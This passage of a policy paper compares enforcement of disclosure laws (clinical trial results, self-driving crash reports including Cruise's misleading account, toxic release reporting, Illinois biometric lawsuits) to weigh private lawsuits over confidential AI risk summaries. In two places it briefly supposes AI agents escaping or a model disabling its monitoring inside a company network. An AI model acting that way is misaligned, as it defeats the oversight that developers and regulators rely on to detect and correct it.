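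These differences are encouraging for AI, where the duties fall on a handful of large companies that can afford compliance staff. But once trial results were overdue, companies were less likely than other sponsors to report them. Some of these companies may have gone out of business, and others may have decided not to report.

It is hard to say how much compliance has changed. An earlier study found that only 13.4 percent of trials had results submitted within a year, but it included trials that the law did not cover. By September 2022 the number of trials due to report had grown to 13,914, of which 37.5 percent had reported on time. In *FDA Focuses on Closing the Clinical Trial Reporting Gap for Research Integrity*, Tidmarsh cites a study he co-wrote that found that reporting improved after the 2017 rule, though many trials still did not comply.

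The latest official figure is from FDA (2026), which found no results for 29.6 percent of the studies that were very likely required to report them, compared with 36.2 percent in 2019. King & Spalding's *FDA Reminds Sponsors and Researchers to Disclose Clinical Trial Results to ClinicalTrials.gov* (2026) notes that the agency did not disclose which period it had examined. Older trials have had longer to file late, so including more of them would lower the figure even if sponsors behaved no better.

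#### Warnings without fines

The FDA can fine a clinical trial sponsor more than $10,000 for each day its results are late. DeVito and colleagues estimated that the agency could have collected over $4 billion in fines by September 2019, but they found no record of it imposing one. In July 2026, the list of enforcement actions on the FDA's ClinicalTrials.gov page showed eight formal notices of noncompliance and no penalties.

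Before sending a formal notice, the FDA sends a preliminary one, which usually gives the sponsor 30 days before the agency looks at the trial again. These warnings seem to work. In *The Importance of Clinical Trial Transparency and FDA Oversight*, written in 2023 when he headed the agency, Califf reported that more than 90 percent of over 100 preliminary notices had led sponsors to deal with the problem. But the agency had issued only 232 since 2013, or about 18 a year, according to *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't* (Wicks and Clissold, 2026). In March 2026 the FDA sent informal reminders about more than 3,000 trials. At its current rate, it would need over 160 years to send a preliminary notice for each of them.

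In 2023 a student-led group, Universities Allied for Essential Medicines, petitioned the FDA to send at least 250 preliminary notices a year and to fine sponsors who ignored them. The FDA refused both requests (FDA, 2024). Its staff have to read confidential files to confirm that the law covers a trial, and a fine requires proof of the violation, a hearing if the sponsor wants one, and possibly two appeals. The agency also cited *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), in which the Supreme Court held that courts generally cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce. The group did get the preliminary notices published, as it had also asked.

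In the same reply, the FDA reported that more than 430 inspections had found few violations. The apparent conflict with the *Lancet* study may reflect different samples, since inspectors do not choose sponsors at random. Inspections and complaints together had produced fewer than 5 percent of the preliminary notices. Most came from searching the agency's data, which is also how the Oxford researchers found the missing results. Their public tracker, the Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science's *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, was still running in November 2026 because the FDA does not publish its own compliance figures.

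People who study the gap disagree about its cause. FDA Commissioner Marty Makary accuses companies of suppressing unfavourable results. Wicks and Clissold, lawyers in the field, blame missed deadlines, staff turnover and confusion over who is responsible. The poor record of government-sponsored trials supports the lawyers' explanation, because a government agency has no share price to protect. Each explanation can be true of some sponsors, and the two call for different remedies. Reminders help sponsors that forget to report, but a sponsor hiding a bad result needs to expect a penalty greater than the harm it would suffer from disclosure.

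The FDA continues to rely on warnings. Russo (2026) reports in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* that the agency sent letters to Duchesnay and Addex in October. One letter to Duchesnay, about a trial of a nausea drug in pregnant adolescents, refers to "potential noncompliance", which is the language of a preliminary notice.

This record suggests that the public register of filings proposed earlier for AI summaries would not be enough unless someone acted on the breaches it revealed. ClinicalTrials.gov already works like such a register, and anyone with the right software can find a missing report within days, but without fines the expected penalty is still zero.

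Even this register is partly confidential, so DeVito and colleagues had to leave out trials whose legal status depended on a field the government does not publish. They checked whether results were present, but not whether they were accurate.

### Self-driving car crashes

In June 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems or advanced driver assistance. Like the duty to report critical safety incidents, the order applies after something has gone wrong. It originally gave companies one day after learning of a serious crash to file a report and ten days to update it. Serious crashes included those that killed someone, sent someone to hospital, set off an airbag or involved a pedestrian. A 2025 amendment relaxed the deadlines.

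NHTSA publishes the reports, but companies can ask it to keep parts confidential, including the description of what happened. The first data, covering July 2021 to mid-May 2022, listed 130 crashes of vehicles with automated driving systems and 392 of vehicles with driver assistance. Tesla reported 273 of the 392.

Nobody knows what share of crashes companies report, and the totals are a poor guide to safety. Tesla's cars send crash data to the company automatically, while a manufacturer without this connection may learn of a crash only when a customer complains. The company with the best monitoring can therefore look the most dangerous. The same could happen in AI if one developer watches its agents closely and reports every escape while another rarely checks. Automatic data collection doesn't guarantee prompt reports either, and in August 2025 NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla for reporting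 some crashes months late, which Tesla attributed to a fault in its data collection.

#### The Cruise case

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her still underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise's first two written reports to NHTSA described the collision but left out the dragging.

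More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company met officials the next day, according to the law firm Cruise hired to investigate. The firm found that staff had planned to play officials a video of the crash instead of explaining what happened, but a poor internet connection interrupted the video at some meetings. The firm blamed bad judgement and hostility towards regulators more than a plan to deceive them.

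California's Department of Motor Vehicles said Cruise had shown it a video that ended at the first stop. The department said it had learned of the dragging from another government agency and had received the full video only on 13 October. Cruise disputed this. The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because the company had misrepresented safety information.

Cruise paid three penalties for its incomplete and misleading accounts:

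- $112,500 to the California Public Utilities Commission, in 2024;
- $1.5 million to NHTSA in September 2024, with at least two years of closer supervision;
- $500,000 in a criminal case that November, in which it admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation. Prosecutors agreed to drop the charge if it met their conditions for three years.

The total of about $2.1 million was trivial for a company in which General Motors had invested billions. Losing its permits did far more damage, because the company could no longer carry passengers without a driver in its main market. Its chief executive resigned within a month of the suspension, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. The crash itself and the loss of public trust contributed to these outcomes, along with the false reporting.

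California could not impose a comparable sanction on an AI developer today, because a developer needs no permit to release a model. But the state's ban on misleading statements would probably cover a report like Cruise's, because an account that ends with the car stopping implies that the car did not move again.

Officials found out quickly because the crash happened on a public street, with an injured victim, rescue workers and cameras. The Hugging Face attack also had an outside victim who could report it. If a model disables its monitoring inside a company's own network, there may be no victim or video, and the developer's logs may be the only evidence.

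### The Toxics Release Inventory

The 1986 law behind *Steel Co.* also created the Toxics Release Inventory, the EPA's annual public record of toxic chemicals that factories release into air, water and land. Congress passed the law after a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. A covered plant must report its releases of each listed chemical it handles above a certain quantity.

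At first, about a third of the plants that owed a report did not file one, according to the EPA's early estimates for 1987. In a 1996 study of plants in Minnesota, the political scientists John Brehm and James Hamilton concluded that ignorance of the law explained missing reports better than evasion did. Small plants had the most trouble, as small sponsors do with clinical trials. Frontier developers helped negotiate the AI laws, so they can't plausibly claim ignorance of them.

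#### Did publication reduce pollution?

Reported releases of the chemicals on the list from the start fell by nearly half between 1988 and 2000. The law set no limits on releases, so its supporters credit publicity. The stock market provides some evidence for this. Hamilton found that companies lost an average of $4.1 million in market value on the day in June 1989 when the first figures came out. In 1997, Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen found that the 40 companies whose share prices had fallen most had since cut their emissions by more than others in their industries.

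These companies faced other pressures besides publicity. Congress tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990, and the EPA ran a voluntary programme to reduce 17 of the chemicals. Nobody collected comparable figures before the inventory began, so researchers cannot tell whether releases were already falling. The heaviest polluters may also have been able to cut their releases most cheaply.

A study of drinking water more convincingly separates the effect of publicity from other causes. From 1998, federal law required water suppliers to tell their customers about violations of safety standards, but only larger suppliers had to mail the reports. Comparing suppliers in Massachusetts, Lori Bennear and Sheila Olmstead found in 2008 that the mailing requirement had reduced violations by 30 to 44 percent. Water customers can recognise a violation and know which supplier to complain to, but readers of an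 AI risk summary that contained no numbers would find it harder to know what to complain about.

#### Are the figures true?

Plants calculate their own releases, and the law requires no measurements beyond those that other laws already require. A plant can report lower releases because it polluted less or because it changed how it estimated them. In 1998, Thomas Natan and Catherine Miller examined large reported reductions and found that some came from changes in how plants counted their waste.

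Reporting thresholds also distort the record. When a plant's use of a chemical falls just below the threshold, its reported releases drop to zero, even if it releases almost as much as before. Bennear estimated that this could account for up to 40 percent of the apparent decline in releases in Massachusetts. Similarly, if an AI developer trained its next model with slightly less than 10^26 operations, that model would be missing from the public record.

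In 2006, Scott de Marchi and Hamilton compared the air emissions that plants reported with the concentrations that EPA monitors recorded nearby, and found that the monitors did not always show the reported declines. They also used Benford's law, under which about 30 percent of the numbers in many naturally occurring sets begin with 1 and under 5 percent with 9. The monitors' readings for lead and nitric acid fitted this pattern much better than the plants' reports did, which suggests that some plants had guessed or invented their numbers.

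Officials could not check California's internal-use summaries this way, because they have no independent measurements to compare them with. CAISI's tests are the closest equivalent to an air monitor, but they cover only the models that companies choose to submit.

### Comparing the four regimes

| Regime | Who can read the reports | Who can enforce | Penalties | Known compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
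| Chemical hazards, section 8(e) | Mostly public once filed, with trade secrets removed | EPA; private people can seek an order | Daily fines; $10.25 million from DuPont | No rate; over 10,000 studies and reports came in under the amnesty |
| Clinical trial results | Everyone | FDA | Over $10,000 a day; none imposed by July 2026 | 41 percent on time and 64 percent at any time, in 2019 |
| Self-driving car crashes | Everyone, with some details removed | NHTSA; prosecutors for false reports | Daily fines; $2 million in federal penalties from Cruise | No rate |
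| Toxics Release Inventory | Everyone | EPA; citizens | Originally up to $25,000 a day | About two-thirds filed for the first year; accuracy uncertain |
| California's internal-use summaries | A few officials | Attorney General | Up to $1 million per violation; none known | Unknown |

In all four industries, people discovered breaches by comparing a company's reports with some other record. Bilott had DuPont's internal files, the Oxford researchers had a list of registered trials, officials had Cruise's video, and de Marchi and Hamilton had air monitor readings. The only records to compare with California's confidential summaries are inside the company, so employees, subpoenas and lawsuits over other harms are the likely ways to find a breach. This pattern may be less general than it looks, because nobody can study the breaches that stayed hidden. Some companies may also have reported fully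 for decades without attracting attention.

The table cannot show which feature of a regime makes companies comply, because it covers only four regimes and they differ in secrecy, penalties, the number and size of their companies, and how easily anyone can notice a missing report. Clinical trial reports are public, fines are absent and compliance is poor. This is weak evidence that fines matter more than publicity, because many trial sponsors are universities and small companies, and the large sponsors did much better under the same rules. The Toxics Release Inventory had both daily fines and citizen suits from the start, but about a third of plants did not file for the first year, probably because many had never heard of it.

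The compliance figures also measure different things. The clinical trial figure is the share of known obligations that sponsors met. The chemical amnesty figure is a count of studies submitted, and because the total owed is unknown, companies may have submitted most of it or only a small part. The Toxics Release Inventory figure is the share of plants that filed, whether or not their numbers were right.

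Better evidence would come from changing one feature of a single regime for only some companies, as the mailing rule for water suppliers did. In March 2026 the FDA sent reminders to sponsors with missing results, apparently to all those it had identified. If it had sent them to a random half instead, it could have compared the two halves six months later. California could not run such an experiment on AI reports because there are only about five large frontier developers, though it could compare how the same companies behave before and after a change in the law.

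## Would private lawsuits improve compliance?

Private lawsuits would probably make developers send more overdue summaries, provided outsiders could see which were overdue. They would do much less to prevent false summaries, and lawsuits over the contents of honest ones could lead developers to test less. The case for private enforcement has four premises: public authorities will miss or tolerate breaches, private plaintiffs can find them, the threat of a lawsuit changes what companies do, and the benefits outweigh the drawbacks.

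Much of the evidence comes from Illinois, whose 2008 biometric privacy law requires private companies to get people's written consent before collecting their fingerprints, face scans or similar identifiers. If a company does not, people can sue it for a fixed sum. Texas and Washington regulate similar conduct but leave enforcement to their attorneys general.

### Will officials miss or tolerate breaches?

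Hartzog argues in *BIPA*, an essay on the Illinois law, that attorneys general have too little money, too many other duties and too little political capital to win fines that deter large companies. When the Federal Trade Commission announced a $5 billion fine against Facebook for privacy failures, the company's share price rose by 2 percent. The FDA's failure to fine sponsors for missing trial results also suggests that government enforcement can be too weak to deter violations.

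Texas shows that state officials can also win large sums from big companies, though they may take more than a decade to start. In July 2024 its attorney general obtained $1.4 billion from Meta, Facebook's parent company, over face recognition, more than twice the $650 million that Facebook had paid to settle a private case in Illinois. But Texas passed its biometric law in 2009 and did not sue anyone under it until 2022, after the Illinois settlement.

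A shortage of government staff is a weaker reason to allow private lawsuits over AI reporting than over fingerprint scanning, because perhaps five companies owe California quarterly summaries, while thousands of Illinois employers scan fingerprints. Private lawsuits would also not replace the officials who read the reports. J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen warned that without federal workers to enforce it, the Great American AI Act would be "just words on paper", the Washington Examiner reported. Private lawsuits would help more where officials know about a breach but do not want to confront the company.

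### Can private plaintiffs find the breaches?

Private lawsuits can improve compliance with Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) because the victim is present when the breach happens. A worker who scans a finger at a time clock knows whether she signed a consent form. Harger (2023), in *Who Benefits from BIPA?*, a study for the technology industry group Chamber of Progress, found that 88 percent of lawsuits under the law were disputes between workers and employers over such time clocks. The study covered 296 federal and 381 state filings, according to Bloomberg Law's *Most Illinois Biometric Privacy Suits Hit Employers, Study Finds* (2023). This suggests that plaintiffs sue over breaches that are easy to see and affect many people in the same way, which may not be the most dangerous breaches.

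Because the summaries are confidential, outsiders can't tell when a developer fails to send one. Lawsuits over other harms sometimes uncover hidden findings, as they did with DuPont's PFOA studies, but only after people have been exposed to the danger. A public register of due dates would let outsiders find missing summaries, and rewarding employees for reporting might expose false ones. Without either measure, plaintiffs would mostly sue over documents that developers have to publish, which officials can already check.

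### Does the threat of a lawsuit change conduct?

In May 2020 the face recognition company Clearview AI cancelled its contracts with private customers in Illinois, hoping to avoid a court order and large damages under the biometric law, as Hartzog describes. Two years later it settled a lawsuit by the American Civil Liberties Union and agreed to stop selling its database to most private companies nationwide.

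Critics of the law also believe that it changed companies' conduct. In its statement *Updates to Illinois Biometric Privacy Law Too Small a Step* (2024), the technology think tank ITIF complains that companies have limited the products they offer in Illinois or left the state. Frontier developers are less likely to leave, since legislators estimate that California, New York and Illinois together make up about 40 percent of the American AI market (Dougherty, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026).

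The number of lawsuits is a poor measure of how many companies comply. Maatman and Riley, in *The Landscape Of Privacy Class Actions Continued To Shift*, give these figures as lawyers who defend companies:

| Period | Lawsuits filed | State of the law |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2016 | About two a year | Unclear whether plaintiffs had to prove harm |
| 2022 | 362 | No proof of harm required since 2019 |
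| 2023 | 417 | From February, five years to sue and a separate claim for every scan |
| 2024 | 427 | From August, one recovery per person for repeated scans |
| 2025 | 150 | First full year of the new limit |

People hardly used the right to sue under Illinois's biometric privacy law in its first decade, even though workers could see the breaches. *The Who, Why, and Where of Biometric Privacy Litigation* (Fensom, Lehmann and colleagues, 2025) connects a rise in federal cases, from 12 in 2018 to 173 in 2020, with the 2019 ruling in the Six Flags thumbprint case, which let people sue without proof of harm.

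The 2024 amendment greatly reduced the damages a worker could claim. Before it, a worker who scanned a finger four times a day, 250 days a year, for five years could have claimed $5 million, at $1,000 for each of her 5,000 scans. Under the amendment, she could claim $1,000 for all of them. In April 2026 a federal appeals court applied the limit to cases already under way when the amendment passed, as Inside Privacy's *Seventh Circuit Holds That BIPA Amendment Applies Retroactively* reports.

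Filings fell by 65 percent in 2025, and Maatman and Riley think plaintiffs' lawyers moved to laws that paid better. Some employers may also have started asking for consent, but the filing figures cannot show how many. The high number of lawsuits before 2025 also does not prove that companies ignored the threat of being sued, because a lawsuit filed in 2023 could concern scans from 2018.

If an AI law allowed citizen suits but sent the penalties to the state, plaintiffs would win no money, so few law firms would bring a suit unless the court made the developer pay their fees. Advocacy groups have other reasons to sue, but they also have to pay their lawyers.

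The threat of lawsuits should work best against companies that omit summaries. A summary, like an Illinois consent form, costs so little that a modest threat should be enough to make a company provide one.

### Are the gains worth the cost?

In the Six Flags case, the Illinois Supreme Court said the cost of complying was "likely to be insignificant" compared with the irreversible harm that careless handling of biometric data could cause. Private enforcement still proved expensive. Taft (2024), a law firm, calls the results ruinous for companies and points to a $228 million verdict in the first case to reach trial. The judge later threw out the damages, and the defendant, the railway company BNSF, settled for $75 million. The restaurant chain White Castle estimated that it could owe its workers more than $17 billion under the rule that counted every scan as a separate violation.

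The people whose data companies had collected received much less. Bradley's *What to Expect When You're Expecting a Biometric Class Action* (2022), a law firm's review of 15 settlements, found an average recovery of $440 per person. Lawyers earned an average of $11.5 million in fees from these class actions, according to Chamber of Progress figures cited by Legal Newsline (2026). The Institute for Legal Reform, part of the US Chamber of Commerce, says that most defendants are small businesses and that the law gives them no time to correct a mistake before a lawsuit.

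An AI reporting law would not have to repeat this. The large sums in Illinois came from multiplying a fixed payment by thousands of people and, until 2024, by every scan. A missing summary is one breach with no identifiable victim. Under the model clause's penalty of $10,000 a day, a summary that was a year late would cost the developer $3.65 million. Small businesses would not have to submit summaries.

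Private lawsuits would have other drawbacks. Developers might have lawyers write every summary and, because the state laws do not define "summary", keep it as short as possible. They might also volunteer much less information to officials if plaintiffs could later obtain the correspondence.

If two lawsuits a year cost everyone involved a total of $4 million, they would have to lower the yearly chance of a $1 billion disaster by roughly 0.4 percentage points to be worth the cost. That reduction is small, but sending two more pages to an office with no power to act on them might not achieve it. The lawsuits would bring a larger gain under a law that let officials demand the underlying tests or suspend a model.

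### Could a reporting duty discourage testing?

A developer can avoid reporting a bad result by not running the test. If developers do this, stricter enforcement could leave both them and the government knowing less.

*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) presents a mathematical model in which firms don't know how much harm their products cause, but can pay for a test to find out. If disclosure is voluntary, firms publish good results and withhold bad ones. Consumers only partly distrust the firms that publish nothing, because some of those firms never ran a test and consumers can't tell which. If disclosure is mandatory, firms that test have to disclose bad results too, so a test is worth less to them and fewer firms pay for one.

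Mandatory disclosure gives consumers more information from each test, but voluntary disclosure can lead to more tests. The model's numerical examples show that either can be better for society. In these examples, one consumer in ten values the product at 7 and the rest value it at 5. The product causes harm of either 4 or 6. Testing costs 0.2 for half the firms and 1 for the other half.

| Chance that the harm is 4 | Disclosure | Value of a test to the firm | Who tests | Social welfare per firm |
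|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 percent | Mandatory | 0.22 | Firms with cheap tests | 0.79 |
| 80 percent | Voluntary | 0.53 | Firms with cheap tests | 0.70 |
| 25 percent | Mandatory | 0.175 | Nobody | 0.15 |
| 25 percent | Voluntary | 0.218 | Firms with cheap tests | 0.163 |

When the product is probably safer, the same firms test under both rules, and mandatory disclosure is better because consumers also learn the bad results. When the product is probably more harmful, mandatory disclosure lowers the value of a test from 0.218 to 0.175. Even a cheap test costs slightly more than that, so all testing stops.

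The model only partly fits AI reports. In the model, firms lose money because consumers read the results and buy less, but no customer reads an internal-use summary. A developer would lose money only if officials asked awkward questions, the release was delayed or someone sued. The model also leaves out a major reason AI developers test, which is to find faults they can fix.

#### A developer's choice

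For a developer that obeys the law, the decision comes down to a comparison. It will test if:

**value of knowing > cost of the test + (chance of a bad result × loss from reporting it)**

Suppose the test costs $2 million, the result is worth $6 million to the developer, and there is a 20 percent chance of a bad result. If reporting a bad result would cost $10 million in delays and extra work, the expected cost of testing is $4 million ($2 million for the test plus 20 percent of $10 million), and the developer tests. If injured people and investors could also use the report against the developer in court, the loss from a bad result might rise to $30 million. The expected cost would then be $8 million, and the developer would not test. Testing stops being worthwhile once that loss exceeds $20 million.

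A less honest developer has another option, which is to run the test and hide a bad result. Under weak enforcement the expected penalty for hiding it might be $100,000, as calculated earlier. Suppose private lawsuits raised this to $25 million. The table shows the developer's most profitable choice, with its expected gain in brackets:

| Loss from reporting a bad result | Weak enforcement | Strong enforcement |
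|---|---|---|
| $10 million | Test and hide ($3.98 million) | Test and report ($2 million) |
| $30 million | Test and hide ($3.98 million) | Do not test ($0) |

Strong enforcement therefore helps in the first row and does harm in the second, where the developer stops running a test that it might have used to fix the model. The difference comes entirely from how much an honest report would harm the company. Lawsuits that use the contents of an honest report to claim damages add to that harm, but lawsuits over missing reports do not, because a developer that reports on time cannot lose one. A legislature can allow lawsuits over missing reports while restricting those that use a report's contents to claim damages.

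### Ways to keep developers testing

#### A duty to test

The most direct answer is to require the tests. Polinsky and Shavell accept that mandatory disclosure would be desirable if government could perfectly regulate what firms find out, but they doubt that regulators know enough to do this. American bicycle makers must test their brakes for a 150-pound rider, but not for a heavier one. Mattress makers must test how a mattress resists a flame for 30 minutes, but not whether its smoke is toxic.

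A fixed list of AI tests would have similar gaps and would go out of date faster. The EU avoids these problems with a general duty to evaluate models, but it is harder to prove that a company has broken a general duty.

A legislature could also make it harder for developers to hide that they have not tested. The model clause requires a developer that made no assessment in a quarter to sign a statement saying so. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, firms with bad results benefit because consumers cannot tell them apart from firms that never tested. Under the clause, a developer with bad results could pass as untested only by signing a false statement. Having to admit every quarter that it had not assessed its models might also embarrass a developer into testing them.

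Strict liability would help in a different way, because a developer that has to pay for any harm its model causes cannot avoid liability by staying ignorant of the risks. Polinsky and Shavell find that mandatory and voluntary disclosure lead to the same result under this rule, because consumers expect compensation and no longer care how risky the product is. The rule works less well for a catastrophe, because the damages could exceed what the company can pay.

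#### Protection for companies that report

Congress has tried to make reporting safer for victims of cyberattacks. Under a 2022 law on critical infrastructure, nobody can sue a company solely for submitting a required report, and the report itself cannot serve as evidence, according to the text on GovInfo. If a company does not report, the agency that collects the reports can ask it for the information and then issue a subpoena.

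An AI law could offer similar protection to developers that report on time, and reduce the penalty for those that admit a late or missing report before anyone else discovers it. The terms would need to be clear, because confusion over the EPA's amnesty later weakened the agency's case against DuPont.

#### Keeping reports out of evidence

Transport law has kept some safety reports out of damages lawsuits for decades. A statute (GovInfo) bars the use of any part of a railway company's accident report in a lawsuit for damages over that accident. A similar rule covers the accident reports of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes. The Board's regulations (eCFR) distinguish these reports, which give the probable cause, from investigators' factual reports, which courts may admit.

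Road safety offers the closest parallel to AI testing. Congress paid states to find and repair dangerous roads, but required them to survey the roads first. States feared that a thorough survey would help accident victims sue over hazards the states had not yet repaired. The Department of Transportation concluded that this fear was making states reluctant to collect the data, so in 1987 Congress barred the survey material from evidence, as Justice Clarence Thomas recounts in an opinion reproduced by CounselStack.

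That opinion, in *Pierce County v. Guillen* (2003), arose from a fatal crash at an intersection in Washington State. The county had already applied for federal money to improve it. The victim's family wanted the county's accident records, and the Supreme Court upheld the ban on using material gathered for the programme. But the ban did not cover records the police had collected for their own purposes, even if the county later used copies in its application.

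An AI law could make the same distinction. A hospital harmed by a coding agent could not show the jury the developer's internal-use summary, but it could still ask for the engineers' original test logs. This would reduce the added legal risk of reporting without making the company immune. Reporting could still hurt the company, because officials might delay a release or the news might leak. Plaintiffs would also lose a convenient piece of evidence.

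The railway rule applies only to damages lawsuits, so the government can still use a report to prove that a company lied in it. But the cyberattack law bars the use of reports in any trial or hearing. If a legislature copied that language into an AI law without an exception, an attorney general might be unable to show a court the false summary that the case is about.

### Where the parties stand

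Legislators in all three states chose enforcement by the attorney general. Dougherty reports that only five Illinois senators voted against SB 315 and that the House passed it unanimously. In her account, sponsors spoke at the signing about the dangers of AI and the need for safeguards but did not explain why they had ruled out private lawsuits. The state's long fight over its biometric law may have influenced them, since the legislature had reduced the damages available under that law two years earlier.

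OpenAI and Anthropic both supported SB 315 with this limit. Their main concern was consistency. An OpenAI representative told senators that the three states could develop "aligned frameworks" that would set a national direction. Their support does not show how either company would have responded to a private right of action.

Industry associations have been more openly hostile to private lawsuits, at least over privacy. Large technology companies opposed a federal privacy bill in 2022 largely because it included a limited right to sue, according to The Record. The trade group TechNet objected to the outside audits in SB 315, saying they would require private companies to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. That complaint would apply more strongly to a jury deciding whether a summary was detailed enough, but it would hardly apply to a lawsuit against a company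 that provided no summary at all.

In September 2026, ARI and 19 other organisations, including Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Future of Life Institute, wrote to Senate leaders asking for government standards, compulsory audits and freedom for states to go further than Congress. They did not ask for a private right of action over missing reports, although consumer and AI safety groups might seem natural supporters of one. They may have limited their demands to what they thought the Senate would accept, since the letter describes them as a minimum.

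Some groups also distrust the courts. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which signed the letter, complained that the Great American AI Act would give large technology companies "the power to shape enforcement through the courts", the Washington Examiner reported.

Bommasani and colleagues would instead involve outsiders by giving legal protection to researchers who test models independently. This would help people find false safety claims without giving them anything to sue for. Hartzog makes the clearest case for private lawsuits, but it concerns biometric data, where every breach has a victim who can appear in court.

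### Designs between public and private enforcement

A legislature could allow private lawsuits alongside enforcement by the attorney general, but limit them based on what officials have done, how the company responds to a warning, or the kind of breach.

| Design | Best at catching | Effect on testing | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawsuit only if officials do not act after notice | Missing summaries, with a public register | Small, because honest reporters face no new claim | Slow, and officials may stop it by bringing a case of their own |
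| Lawsuit only if the company does not correct the breach in time | Summaries that a company refuses to send | Very small | Filing late costs nothing |
| Lawsuit only over false reports | Hidden bad results | Uncertain, because more tests mean more statements to get wrong | Outsiders rarely have the evidence |
| Right to a public answer from the attorney general | Breaches that officials would prefer to ignore | Almost none | No penalty unless the office decides to sue |

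Allowing lawsuits only over false reports would target dishonest companies, but it would also give developers a reason to file nothing. A company that filed a careless summary could face a private lawsuit, while one that filed no summary could face action only from the attorney general. If lawsuits were allowed only over missing reports, a company could avoid them by filing a report with no content.

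A period for correcting mistakes suits the kind of case the Institute for Legal Reform has in mind, such as an employer that forgot a consent form. It is much less suitable for an AI developer, so the model clause lets a company correct only an isolated lapse.

Under the last design, a person who noticed a missing summary could file a complaint, and the attorney general would have 60 days to sue or publish a reason for not suing. This would cost little and avoid most disputes about standing in state courts. It would also show whether officials tolerate breaches. The case for private enforcement assumes that they do, and of its assumptions, this one has the least evidence for AI. A legislature could then add a right to sue if the published reasons were poor.

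If a legislature wanted private lawsuits from the start, it could let outsiders sue over missing summaries if officials did not act, and reward employees who prove that a summary was false. It could also bar plaintiffs from using honest summaries in damages lawsuits, while leaving the original test records available. In the worked example, such a law would raise the penalty for hiding a bad result without adding much to the cost of reporting one. A developer that expected to lose $10 million by reporting would then test and report. One that expected to lose $30 million from a delayed release alone would still choose not to test unless the law required it.
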